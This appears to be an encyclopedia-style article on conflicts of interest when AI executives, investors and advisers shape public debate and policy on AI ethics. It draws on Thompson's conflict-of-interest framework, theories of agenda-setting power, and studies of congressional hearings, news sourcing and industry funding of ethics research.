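# Conflicts of interest when technology leaders set the terms of public debate on AI ethics

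## What a conflict of interest is, and who has one in AI

Founders, executives and investors in artificial intelligence (AI) companies are among the most widely heard voices on the dangers and ethics of AI and how governments should respond. They testify to legislatures, sit on advisory councils and pay for research. Many of them also stand to gain or lose very large sums depending on what governments decide. Ethicists and lawyers call this a conflict of interest. The term describes a person's circumstances, so someone can have a conflict without having done anything wrong. Much of the quarrelling over who in AI is "conflicted" arises because people hear the word as an accusation.

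Much of the standard vocabulary for conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have financial ties to the companies whose products they test and prescribe. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out a framework in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), and the US Institute of Medicine drew on his work for a 2009 report.

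### Primary and secondary interests

Under the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, people have a conflict of interest when their situation exposes their professional judgement or conduct on a primary interest to the risk of undue influence from a secondary one. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, also requires that the risk be substantial and that belief in it be reasonable in the light of past cases. The primary interest is whatever a role obliges a person to serve, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or truthful advice for an adviser. The secondary interest is whatever else the person stands to gain or lose, such as money, promotion, recognition or the good of a relative. Most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest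 in a decision.

A person can have a conflict of interest even if they are sincere and their judgement is correct. People often say that money would never sway them, but Thompson gives three reasons not to rely on such assurances: outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, decision makers do not always know their own, and an inquiry thorough enough to find out would be intolerably intrusive. Nor is it enough to judge the advice and ignore the adviser's finances, as some people propose, because most people who rely on expert advice cannot judge it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close, with respectable reasons on each side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the adviser.

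A conflict of interest may lead to bias, corruption or regulatory capture. Bias is a consistent lean in someone's judgement. A conflict makes it more likely, but people can be biased without a stake or judge fairly despite a large one. Thompson argued that once a gift or shareholding has distorted a decision, the case becomes a different offence, such as negligence, abuse of power or bribery. Showing corruption of that kind requires proof about a particular act. Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome against the public interest. It can happen without any corrupt officials, through what writers call cultural capture, the pull of shared background, personal networks and the industry's prestige. Showing capture requires evidence about the outcome and its cause, which a list of an adviser's shareholdings cannot supply.

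### A worked example

Suppose a founder owns 10 per cent of an AI company worth $20 billion, a stake of $2 billion. (All figures here are invented.) A legislative committee asks her to advise on a bill that would require every developer of advanced models to hold a licence. Compliance would cost $30 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 1 per cent of her company's annual revenue of $3 billion, but half the revenue of a rival that takes in $60 million. If such rivals left the market and her company's value rose by 5 per cent as a result, her stake would gain $100 million. If her testimony raised the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, her expected gain from testifying would be about $10 million.

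Her primary interest is giving accurate advice on whether licensing would protect the public, and her secondary interest is the stake. The legislators rely on her advice, and the public and the smaller companies rely on it indirectly. She has a conflict of interest even if she believes what she says and the bill is a good one, because a committee without technical staff cannot tell her from an equally fluent founder who is wrong.

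Thompson judges how serious a conflict is by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do, using three criteria for each.

| Criterion | In the example |
|---|---|
| Value of the secondary interest | A possible gain of $100 million, far above any salary |
| Scope of the relationship | She founded the company and still owns a tenth of it |
| Extent of discretion | She chooses which risks to describe and which remedies to mention |
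| Value of the primary interest | Public safety |
| Scope of the consequences | The law would bind every developer in the country |
| Extent of accountability | Nobody independent reviews her advice, and she pays no penalty for error |

The rival's founder also has a conflict of interest. The founder owns 30 per cent of a company worth $200 million, and could lose that $60 million, quite possibly almost all of their wealth, if the licence closed the business. The committee therefore cannot avoid conflicts of interest by listening only to the bill's opponents.

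Thompson also argued that reviewers catch faults in particular decisions more easily than faults in a general direction. Peer review, for instance, checks the results of one project better than it checks where a whole field is heading. A committee might find an error in the founder's cost estimate and never ask why it was discussing licences instead of liability for harm. Influence over which questions people discuss, rather than how they answer them, is called agenda-setting, and ordinary review is poorly placed to detect it.

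### Which interests count

Financial interests include salary, equity and fees. Personal interests arise from family, friendship and rivalry. Ideological and reputational interests, which are harder to identify, include a conviction, the success of a cause, and the standing that comes from having been right. Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and compare, and Thompson said explicitly that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other interests.

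Not everyone agrees that convictions belong on the list. *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, from the World Association of Medical Editors, includes "intellectual passion", the tendency to favour a position one has already taken. *Managing Conflicts of Interest* describes a broader code from NICE, the UK's health guideline body, under which a clear public statement of opinion on the matter at hand can count as a personal interest. Most medical writers accept that non-financial interests can create conflicts. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) examined 206 articles and found that 96 per cent took this view, while about 3 per cent did not. However, these figures only count opinions. Editorials, letters and commentaries made up 45 per cent of the sample, and only six articles discussed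 actual instances.

The minority has the more careful argument. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) proposed three tests for telling a conflict of interest from an interest. First, a person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but cannot get rid of their training or beliefs. Second, a conflict pushes judgement in a predictable direction, whereas a scientist who wants fame may seek it on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can spread well beyond one individual, as when a sponsor's money biases a whole body of research. Bero and Grundy also gave examples of what happens when institutions ignore the distinction. In a 2005 Scottish tobacco case, the judge considered the company's paid experts less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the subject. They also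 cited an analysis of US drug advisory committees, which found that every exclusion for an "intellectual conflict" led to a decision that favoured industry, and that no committee had excluded an expert for supporting a product.

Broad definitions of a conflict of interest can also exclude useful people. Harvard's Ash Center describes an example from Thompson and the political scientist Archon Fung, in which the rules kept an education economist away from federal policy on student loans because she had such a loan herself, as tens of millions of Americans do.

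AI fits these tests awkwardly. An ordinary scientist's convictions have little influence beyond the scientist's own work, but a billionaire can fund institutes, fellowships and election campaigns that promote theirs, giving those convictions the reach that Bero and Grundy associated with sponsorship. Some ideological interests can also be given up. Someone who believes that AI threatens humanity, or that the threat is a fantasy, can't sell that belief but can resign from an organisation that depends on it. A strong opinion about AI is therefore a weak ground for alleging a conflict. A better ground is a salary, a following or an institution that would suffer if the opinion changed, and campaigners and academic critics can have those as readily as executives.

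### Whom a chief executive owes advice

A more basic objection is that executives who speak in public may have no primary interest to betray. The law professor Marc Rodwin argued in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* for keeping the traditional legal definition, under which a conflict requires both an obligation to serve some party or perform some role and an incentive or rival loyalty that encourages a breach. By that definition, a chief executive who defends the company on television is an interested party but has no conflict, because the executive's duty is to the company. A sensible audience gives the defense less weight for that reason.

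Governments often do not discount what technology executives say about AI. *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review, argues that officials treat these executives as impartial experts because they run AI companies, giving them "dual hats". When Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate committee in 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked him to "tell us what rules to implement". An executive who accepts such an invitation takes on the role of an adviser, including an adviser's obligation to the public.

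There is a reasonable case for inviting technology leaders into the debate despite their conflicts of interest, because their companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Governments have contracted out their technical work for decades, and the Oxford Political Review reports that industry released 51 major machine learning models in 2023, while universities produced 15. Thompson accepted a similar trade-off in medicine, where the person who discovered a new treatment and holds its patent may be the only one able to help design a sound trial of it. But he attached conditions, chiefly independent oversight, without which managing a conflict amounts to permitting it.

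### The roles one person can combine

A technology leader may be a founder, executive, shareholder, donor, board member, government adviser and public commentator at the same time. Executives and board members owe duties to their company. Shareholders profit when its value rises, and founders also have their reputations tied to it. Donors decide which organisations grow. But government advisers owe the public candid advice, and commentators owe their audience at least honesty.

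Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic and a frequent writer on AI risk, combines most of these roles. In October, each of the company's seven co-founders held about 240 million shares, worth some $14 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The company's share offering followed in November, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. Under the prospectus, the seven control 50.1 per cent of the votes, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them, as Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.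 A founder who honoured it in full would still keep $2.8 billion of a $14 billion stake, and would gain a donor's influence over the causes that received the rest.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has comparable interests and opposes much of the regulation that AI safety advocates want. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, reported that the firm pressed for an executive order against state AI laws and helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections but cannot give to candidates. Johnston wrote for the Midas Project, a campaign group with its own cause. Andreessen has also sat for years on the board of Meta, which builds AI models, as Masnick (2026) noted in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. In June 2026 he joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises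 the Pentagon's leaders on questions that affect what the military buys. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*, reported that Andreessen Horowitz has billions invested in areas those decisions affect, that the appointment is legal, and that Andreessen's financial disclosure remains sealed.

Other leaders became formal advisers in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists thirteen members, among them:

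- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, whose AI products federal policy would govern.
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose sales depend partly on which countries Washington lets it supply.
- Larry Ellison, executive chairman of Oracle and a major backer of a son's media conglomerate, which adds a family tie and a stake in the press to a financial interest.

Andreessen has a seat as well, so Meta's chief executive and one of its longtime directors both advise the president, as do Ellison and Oracle's former chief executive, Safra Catz. The American Institute of Physics counted one university scientist among the first thirteen members, though the White House said it would appoint more members. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Altman and Elon Musk were not on the list.

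These appointments meet even Rodwin's strict test, since a presidential adviser has a public role to perform, but they do not show that anyone has performed it badly. The council's co-chair, David Sacks, is a venture capitalist with AI investments, and holding those investments while in the post is a conflict of interest. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence, also accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). That accusation would need evidence about his decisions.

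### "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Broadly, the ethics of AI covers everything that developers and users of AI ought or ought not to do. Within the field, "AI ethics" has come to refer more narrowly to work on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination in hiring and policing, surveillance, and the treatment of the workers who label data. Many of its researchers came from computer science, law, sociology and civil rights advocacy. "AI safety" usually means work to prevent accidents and loss of control as systems grow more capable. It includes work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The AI safety community grew partly from philosophical writing on superintelligence and partly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. The two groups had different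 training, funders and meeting places, and by the early 2020s some members of each saw the other as a distraction.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) found that concern for AI safety underlay the unusual corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI. At OpenAI it was the stated reason for placing a nonprofit alongside a profit-making business. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who was a co-founder, chief executive and director, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was chief executive again under a new board. One source attributed the struggle to a split between supporters of commercialisation and supporters of the nonprofit mission.

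## How a few people come to define the ethical questions

The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety is largely about which problems deserve attention, a question that isn't decided by vote. Legislators have few hearing days and reporters have little space, so both tend to turn to people they have already heard of. That gives technology leaders a good deal of room to set the agenda well before anyone debates a bill. Political scientists and sociologists have argued about this kind of influence since the 1960s, and four of their theories fit AI well enough to be worth testing.

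### Four theories of influence

In 1961 the political scientist Robert Dahl published a study of power in New Haven, Connecticut, based on who got their way in disputed public decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method missed a second form of power. People also exercise power when they reinforce values and procedures that limit politics to questions harmless to themselves, so that disputes they might lose never begin. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, leaving no dispute for a researcher counting votes to record.

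*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, said that public discussion concentrated on generated text and images and largely ignored the use of AI in policing, surveillance and the military. When those uses did come up, the researcher said, companies treated them as someone else's concern and so avoided both criticism and regulation.

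A question can also be missing from the agenda because few people care about it. To show that someone kept it off, a researcher has to find people with a grievance who tried to raise it, then trace who deflected them. Bachrach and Baratz's explanation would be weaker if the question were just as absent where companies had little influence, or if it came up openly and lost. The European Union provides some contrary evidence on policing. Technology companies lobbied hard over its AI Act, yet police use of facial recognition was among the most fiercely contested points in the final negotiations of December 2023. American legislators might also have taken up the issue if they had heard from different people, but that is a guess.

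The political theorist Steven Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz's account of power was incomplete because they still looked for grievances. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the most effective power prevents grievances from forming by shaping what people want or what they believe is possible. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, applied this idea to US Senate hearings in which witnesses and senators spoke of AI development as inevitable. If legislators believe this, few will want to propose stopping development, so nobody will have to defeat such a proposal.

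Lukes's theory is the hardest of the four to test because it depends on a claim about what people would want if nobody had influenced them. Without knowing that, a believer can read agreement with the industry as proof of its influence and disagreement as proof that the influence is incomplete. The clearest evidence against the theory would be people who have heard the industry's message for years and still want what the industry resists, and there are many of them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI, and a Pew survey in which 60 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with its use in their own health care.

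There is also weaker evidence on the other side. Stone, in *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), sampled 300,000 words on AI from politicians, officials, companies, advocates and the public in the EU, UK and US. Almost all of the discussion used four metaphors, including a journey, a race and a war, and Stone concluded that the public keeps adopting the industry's worldview. But people can think of AI as a race and still want it regulated. Politicians also talked about technological races long before AI companies existed, so the metaphor may not have come from the industry.

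In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drink-driving in the United States, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield used the term "ownership" for the authority to define a problem and say what causes it. Other people look to a problem's owners for a solution. Americans mostly blamed drink-driving deaths on reckless drivers, although they could also have blamed the design of cars or the lack of any other way home from a bar. Gusfield also noticed that some groups work to disown a problem so that nobody expects them to fix it.

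Frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a striking degree of control over how catastrophic risk is defined and handled. They run many of the tests, publish the safety policies and suggest the thresholds at which rules should apply. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The examples were Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House the same year. The companies also disclaim responsibility for some problems, and another interviewee said they claim to have no information about working conditions at the firms that supply their data.

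Outsiders sometimes get their own definition of an AI problem accepted, and if they did so regularly, it would count against Gusfield's theory as applied here. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and journalism in January 2024, the witnesses were a magazine publisher, a journalism professor and the heads of two media trade associations. No AI company testified. The publishers had taken ownership of that problem, and their revenue depended on how Congress defined it.

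In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the law professor James Kwak argued that American bank regulators so often agreed with the banks before the 2008 crisis, even with no bribe or job offer in view, because people tend to adopt the views of those they identify with, look up to or know socially. The British prime minister Rishi Sunak showed this kind of admiration in November 2023, when he deferentially interviewed Elon Musk on stage at the close of the first global AI safety summit, although Musk owned an AI company that Sunak's government might have had to regulate. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that elected officials want to be near "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and present the engineers who build the systems as the only people who understand them.

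Deference to status is easy to confuse with being persuaded by a good argument. Kwak's theory would gain support if officials accepted a claim from a famous executive after rejecting the same claim, with the same evidence, from an obscure engineer. It would lose support if the speaker's identity made no difference, or if ordinary incentives, such as the hope of a later job, explained the agreement. Part of the theory already seems not to fit AI, since none of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance.

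### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and they also asked for a dedicated regulator, audits, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most senior academics in the field, and Musk, who had given the institute money and had registered his company xAI earlier that month.

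In the second text, a single sentence published on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. So did Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that month to speak freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). The three companies would have lost half a year of work under the pause, while the statement committed them to nothing in particular.

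No leading company paused. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearings that Leach studied. At one in July, where Bengio and Russell were both witnesses, he said that experts had asked for a pause but "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

Politicians took up the question raised by the pause letter far more readily than its demand for a pause. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded with an open letter calling for a global summit. The British government announced in June that it would host one. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

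Other causes besides the letters contributed to this. Tens of millions of people had tried ChatGPT since its release in November 2022. Private access may have mattered as much as the public letters. Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement appeared, and the four said they had discussed "existential threats", among other subjects.

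The letters also suggest that industry does not set the agenda alone. Two nonprofits wrote them, academics gave them much of their authority, and one letter asked for something the leading companies did not want. When executives began calling for a slowdown in autumn 2026, they were returning to a question that outsiders had pushed into public debate three years earlier. Some critics hold that the letters displaced present harms from the agenda, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

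### From an essay to a draft rule

The licensing proposal shows how an idea spreads, because so much of the process was public. In February 2023 Sam Altman published an essay on OpenAI's website about preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He wrote that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems. A month later, the organisers of the pause letter quoted that passage and replied that the point had arrived. Also in March, Altman told ABC News that he and his colleagues were a little scared of the technology, and other outlets widely repeated the remark.

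In May he testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee. When Senator Kennedy asked him for rules, he recommended an agency to license the most capable models, along with safety standards and independent audits. On 8 September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation, which Congress never enacted. Its first proposal was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body.

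At each of these steps, somebody other than Altman could have dropped the licensing idea. An editor decided that the interview was news, committee staff drew up the witness list, and two senators chose what to put in the framework. The senators may not have got the idea from him. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a persistent critic of OpenAI, also recommended a new agency at the May hearing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, also from industry, disagreed with Altman and wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses instead. The senators' framework would also have let people sue AI companies for harm, which was not among Altman's three recommendations.

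Executives face less competition early in the policy process than its formal openness suggests. A think-tank executive in Europe told Wei and colleagues that the period before a draft exists may be the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like, and that the most powerful companies could be more involved then than anyone else. The public usually gets its chance later, when an agency asks for comments, and hardly anyone takes it. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University compared consultations on AI policy and counted 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Policymakers rarely showed whether the comments had changed anything, according to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers*.

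### Whom reporters quote

Most executives' claims reach legislators and voters through the news, and several researchers have counted whom it quotes. Birhane and colleagues cite two such counts as evidence that the industry dominates coverage. In a 2023 study for Rootcause, Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden examined 1,000 articles and found that corporate voices were by far the most quoted and that no civil society voice was among the top 25. Birhane and colleagues report that the other count found that the *New York Times* gave 67 per cent of its quotations to technology companies and 6 per cent to civil society.

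In *Selective Perspectives* (2024), Barakat counted people rather than quotations. Of the people whom the *Times* quoted in its AI coverage between January and March 2024, 67 per cent worked in commercial technology and 6 per cent in civil society organisations. An executive quoted in twenty articles could therefore be more or less dominant than the percentage implies, depending on how Barakat treated repeats. The period also matters because Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February, and reporters covering a dispute between technology companies will naturally quote people from technology companies.

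The labels given to sources are in some ways more revealing than the percentages. Barakat's article *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* cites industry employees whom the newspaper called "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor whom it called an "outside expert". Another story reduced the views of civil society groups and academics to a list of worries, without naming any of the groups or academics.

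The Rootcause figure needs a different caution, because a ranking of the 25 most quoted will favour companies even if the two sides get similar space overall. A company speaks through a few famous people, while civil society consists of hundreds of small organisations. The researchers also worked with more than print. *Reframing AI in Civil Society*, The Maybe's notice for a talk on the study, mentions 30,000 YouTube videos and thousands of articles.

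Both counts come from people who want the balance to change. Barakat works at The Maybe, a group that says it challenges "the power and politics of tech". The European AI & Society Fund, which exists to give civil society more influence over AI policy, says in *Shaping the AI debate* that it supported the Rootcause research. The fund also helps to finance the Dublin laboratory where Birhane works. A reader who would trust a count by Google less for similar reasons should also trust these counts less, though the ties do not make the numbers wrong.

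Academic researchers with less at stake have found a more mixed pattern. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites an analysis of British coverage in 2018, which found that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and that nearly 60 per cent of articles centred on industry products or announcements. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined a quality newspaper and a tabloid in each of the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland. It found that both scientists and business people had high "standing", meaning that they spoke in articles and were not merely the subject, and that journalists themselves supplied much of the context. Articles mostly presented AI as progress or as an economic matter, usually favourably, and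 discussed its ethics comparatively little.

That study is more recent than Barakat's, but it covers older articles, ending in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Zai and colleagues also checked their hand coding against software that picks out names. The software exaggerated the role of politicians, because newspapers often name people who do not speak in the article. The same problem could affect any count of how often the press mentions Altman or Musk.

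A newspaper can quote executives constantly and still be critical of them. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on an analysis of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023, which found coverage more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. Barakat studied one of these newspapers. Counts of sources are therefore better evidence of who starts a debate than of whose views prevail.

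Much of the public conversation now bypasses newspapers. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he warned that the world was in peril, and Fortune reported that his announcement got about a million views in two days. But most of what people watch about AI has little to do with such warnings. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* describes an analysis of about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, which language models sorted by topic and the researchers weighted by views. Existential risk made up 8 per cent of the content critical of AI, compared with 22 per cent for the theft of creative work. Popular videos about existential risk often featured Hinton or other well-known figures, so a few famous people do seem to lead that part of the discussion, but not the rest.

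The researchers found the videos by searching for keywords, and watching a video doesn't prove agreement with it. Still, elites evidently have less control over TikTok feeds than over summit agendas, and the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that prominent people decide what everyone else worries about. Campaigners have reached a similar conclusion from experience. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, whereas concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as job losses.

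### What senators took from their witnesses

Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight between May 2023 and September 2024. Leach sorted the 15 hours of testimony into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation's values and interests by building it.

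Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and puts the number at ten out of sixteen in the article's main text. The appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of whom (38 per cent) Leach labels simply "Tech Industry". In total, 13 of the 21 (62 per cent) have labels that mention the industry, past or present.

The larger number includes people no company would have chosen to represent it, such as Marcus; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who studies AI ethics; William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and criticised it; and Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman. Three of the eight people with the plain industry label ran small companies that work on deepfakes. The industry was well represented, but "overwhelmingly" is accurate only if a former employee who attacks a company counts as its representative.

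Leach's best example of a senator adopting an industry claim concerns the benefits of AI. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to build tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and technology to help stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without repeating Altman's caveat. Blumenthal also mentioned screening X-rays, which AI systems were already doing.

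Other examples are less convincing when put in chronological order. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May, and Dally at the third, in September. Leach also presents Senator Chris Coons as taking up the theme of American values against the Chinese system after industry witnesses had laid it out. But Coons also spoke at the first hearing, and a leading example of the industry's version comes from the fifth, eleven months later.

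Perhaps the senators had picked up these ideas from the industry somewhere else. They may equally have been repeating clichés that everyone in Washington knew, and many of them had worried about Chinese technology for years. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare what the same senators said before 2023 with what they said afterwards, and check whether they took up claims from academics and campaigners as readily as from executives. The grandest promise in Leach's article came from Russell, whom Leach classes purely as an academic. He told the July hearing that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

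### How much influence amounts to capture

Influence over what legislators discuss is not in itself regulatory capture, because it may not lead to harmful policy. The interviews by Wei and colleagues are the most direct evidence of how specialists see industry influence on AI policy. In January and February 2024, the lead author showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13, influence over academics in ten, and influence over the media and the effects of the industry's status on policymakers in seven each.

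Most interviewees nevertheless did not believe the industry had already captured US policy. Those who worried about the future mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, the danger raised most often in public arguments about licensing. One of the three thought this danger was irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

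The researchers did not choose the interviewees at random, and they approached nobody working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table may also have prompted people to mention channels they would not have thought of unaided. The interviews show that informed people outside the companies, most of them in think tanks, advocacy groups and universities, were worried about agenda-setting in early 2024, but not how often agenda-setting succeeds. Wei and colleagues say they are not claiming that capture has happened. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies and investors whose interests the accusations seem to serve, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

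Birhane and colleagues tried to document the industry's methods from news reports. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, hyping technologies, and governments adopting the industry's framing. Two researchers then read each of 100 articles and marked which mechanisms appeared, recording 249 instances. Nearly half of the articles also contained an argument used to justify the industry's position. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

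Headline figures like these can easily mislead, and the researchers warn that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". The warning is justified because the sample combines two different sets of articles. Team members had originally collected 25 for their relevance to the subject, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters for coverage around AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* wrongly describes all 100 as coverage of those events. The two sets differ considerably, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of the first and 3 per cent of the second.

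The readers also found the categories hard to apply. Working separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the rest by discussion. More fundamentally, the study counts reports of behaviour that might lead to capture as "instances". A minister who says that regulation harms innovation adds to the total even if no rule changes, and even if the minister is right about the rule. Birhane and colleagues still conclude that policymakers should treat the extent of capture as an emergency. Their list is a useful guide for investigators, but by their own account the study cannot establish the extent of capture.

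### Why legislators and reporters still need insiders

A committee that refused to hear from AI companies would learn about a new system from people who had only used it or read about it. Wei and colleagues accept that industry has an important role in making policy. One of their interviewees, a former congressional staffer, remembered a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent witnesses who had once fought cybercrime for the government. The witnesses gave the committee "genuinely helpful information", mixed with points that suited their employer.

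Officials' ignorance can also help companies. Another interviewee recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said existing rules went unapplied for so long partly because officials did not understand what was happening. A legislature that shuts out technical people to stay independent could make the same mistake with AI.

This is a strong argument for asking executives how their systems work, what they cost and how they fail, but a much weaker one for letting them decide which problems come first. Knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to say how much risk the public should accept, or whether discrimination in hiring matters more than a possible catastrophe. Technical questions and questions about priorities are hard to keep apart in a hearing. The same former staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have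 better statistics, and compared it to debating strategy with the military on the military's own terms. An expert at a British think tank worried that this turns a political issue in which many groups have a stake into one for specialists alone.

Reporters face a similar choice with less time. They can hardly cover a product launch without quoting the company, but they can decide whether its chief executive should also explain what the product will do to schools or employment. They could turn to former employees instead, as Blumenthal's subcommittee did when it devoted its last hearing on AI to "insiders' perspectives", with Toner, Saunders and Mitchell among the witnesses. Former employees know the companies from within and no longer answer to them, though they may still own shares or be in a public dispute with them. Reporters could also turn to university researchers, but many of them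 have industry ties too. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* noted in 2019 that more and more academic AI researchers were joining companies, and that nobody knew how this affected what they said in public.

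## Company money in AI ethics research

Technology companies pay for some university research on AI and sponsor the conferences where academics present it. This money may influence which questions researchers study and who advances in the field. That worry is more serious than faked results, which few critics allege.

### The turn to ethics after 2016

In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to study good practice, and universities and nonprofits could join. A year later the MIT Media Lab and a Harvard research centre started a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance. Most of the money came from the technology investors Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman. Microsoft published ethical principles for AI in January 2018, and Google published guidelines that June. Between those dates, the press reported that a political consultancy had obtained data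 on more than 50 million Facebook users and that Google was supplying computer vision software to the Pentagon.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the Media Lab's AI ethics group, thought the companies were trying to head off regulation. In The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that a government can leave a technology such as facial recognition unregulated, require technical adjustments to it, or restrict or ban it, and that only the third option seriously threatens sales. Talk of "bias" and "fairness" therefore suits companies, because it implies that engineers can fix the product. In 2019, for example, four American cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

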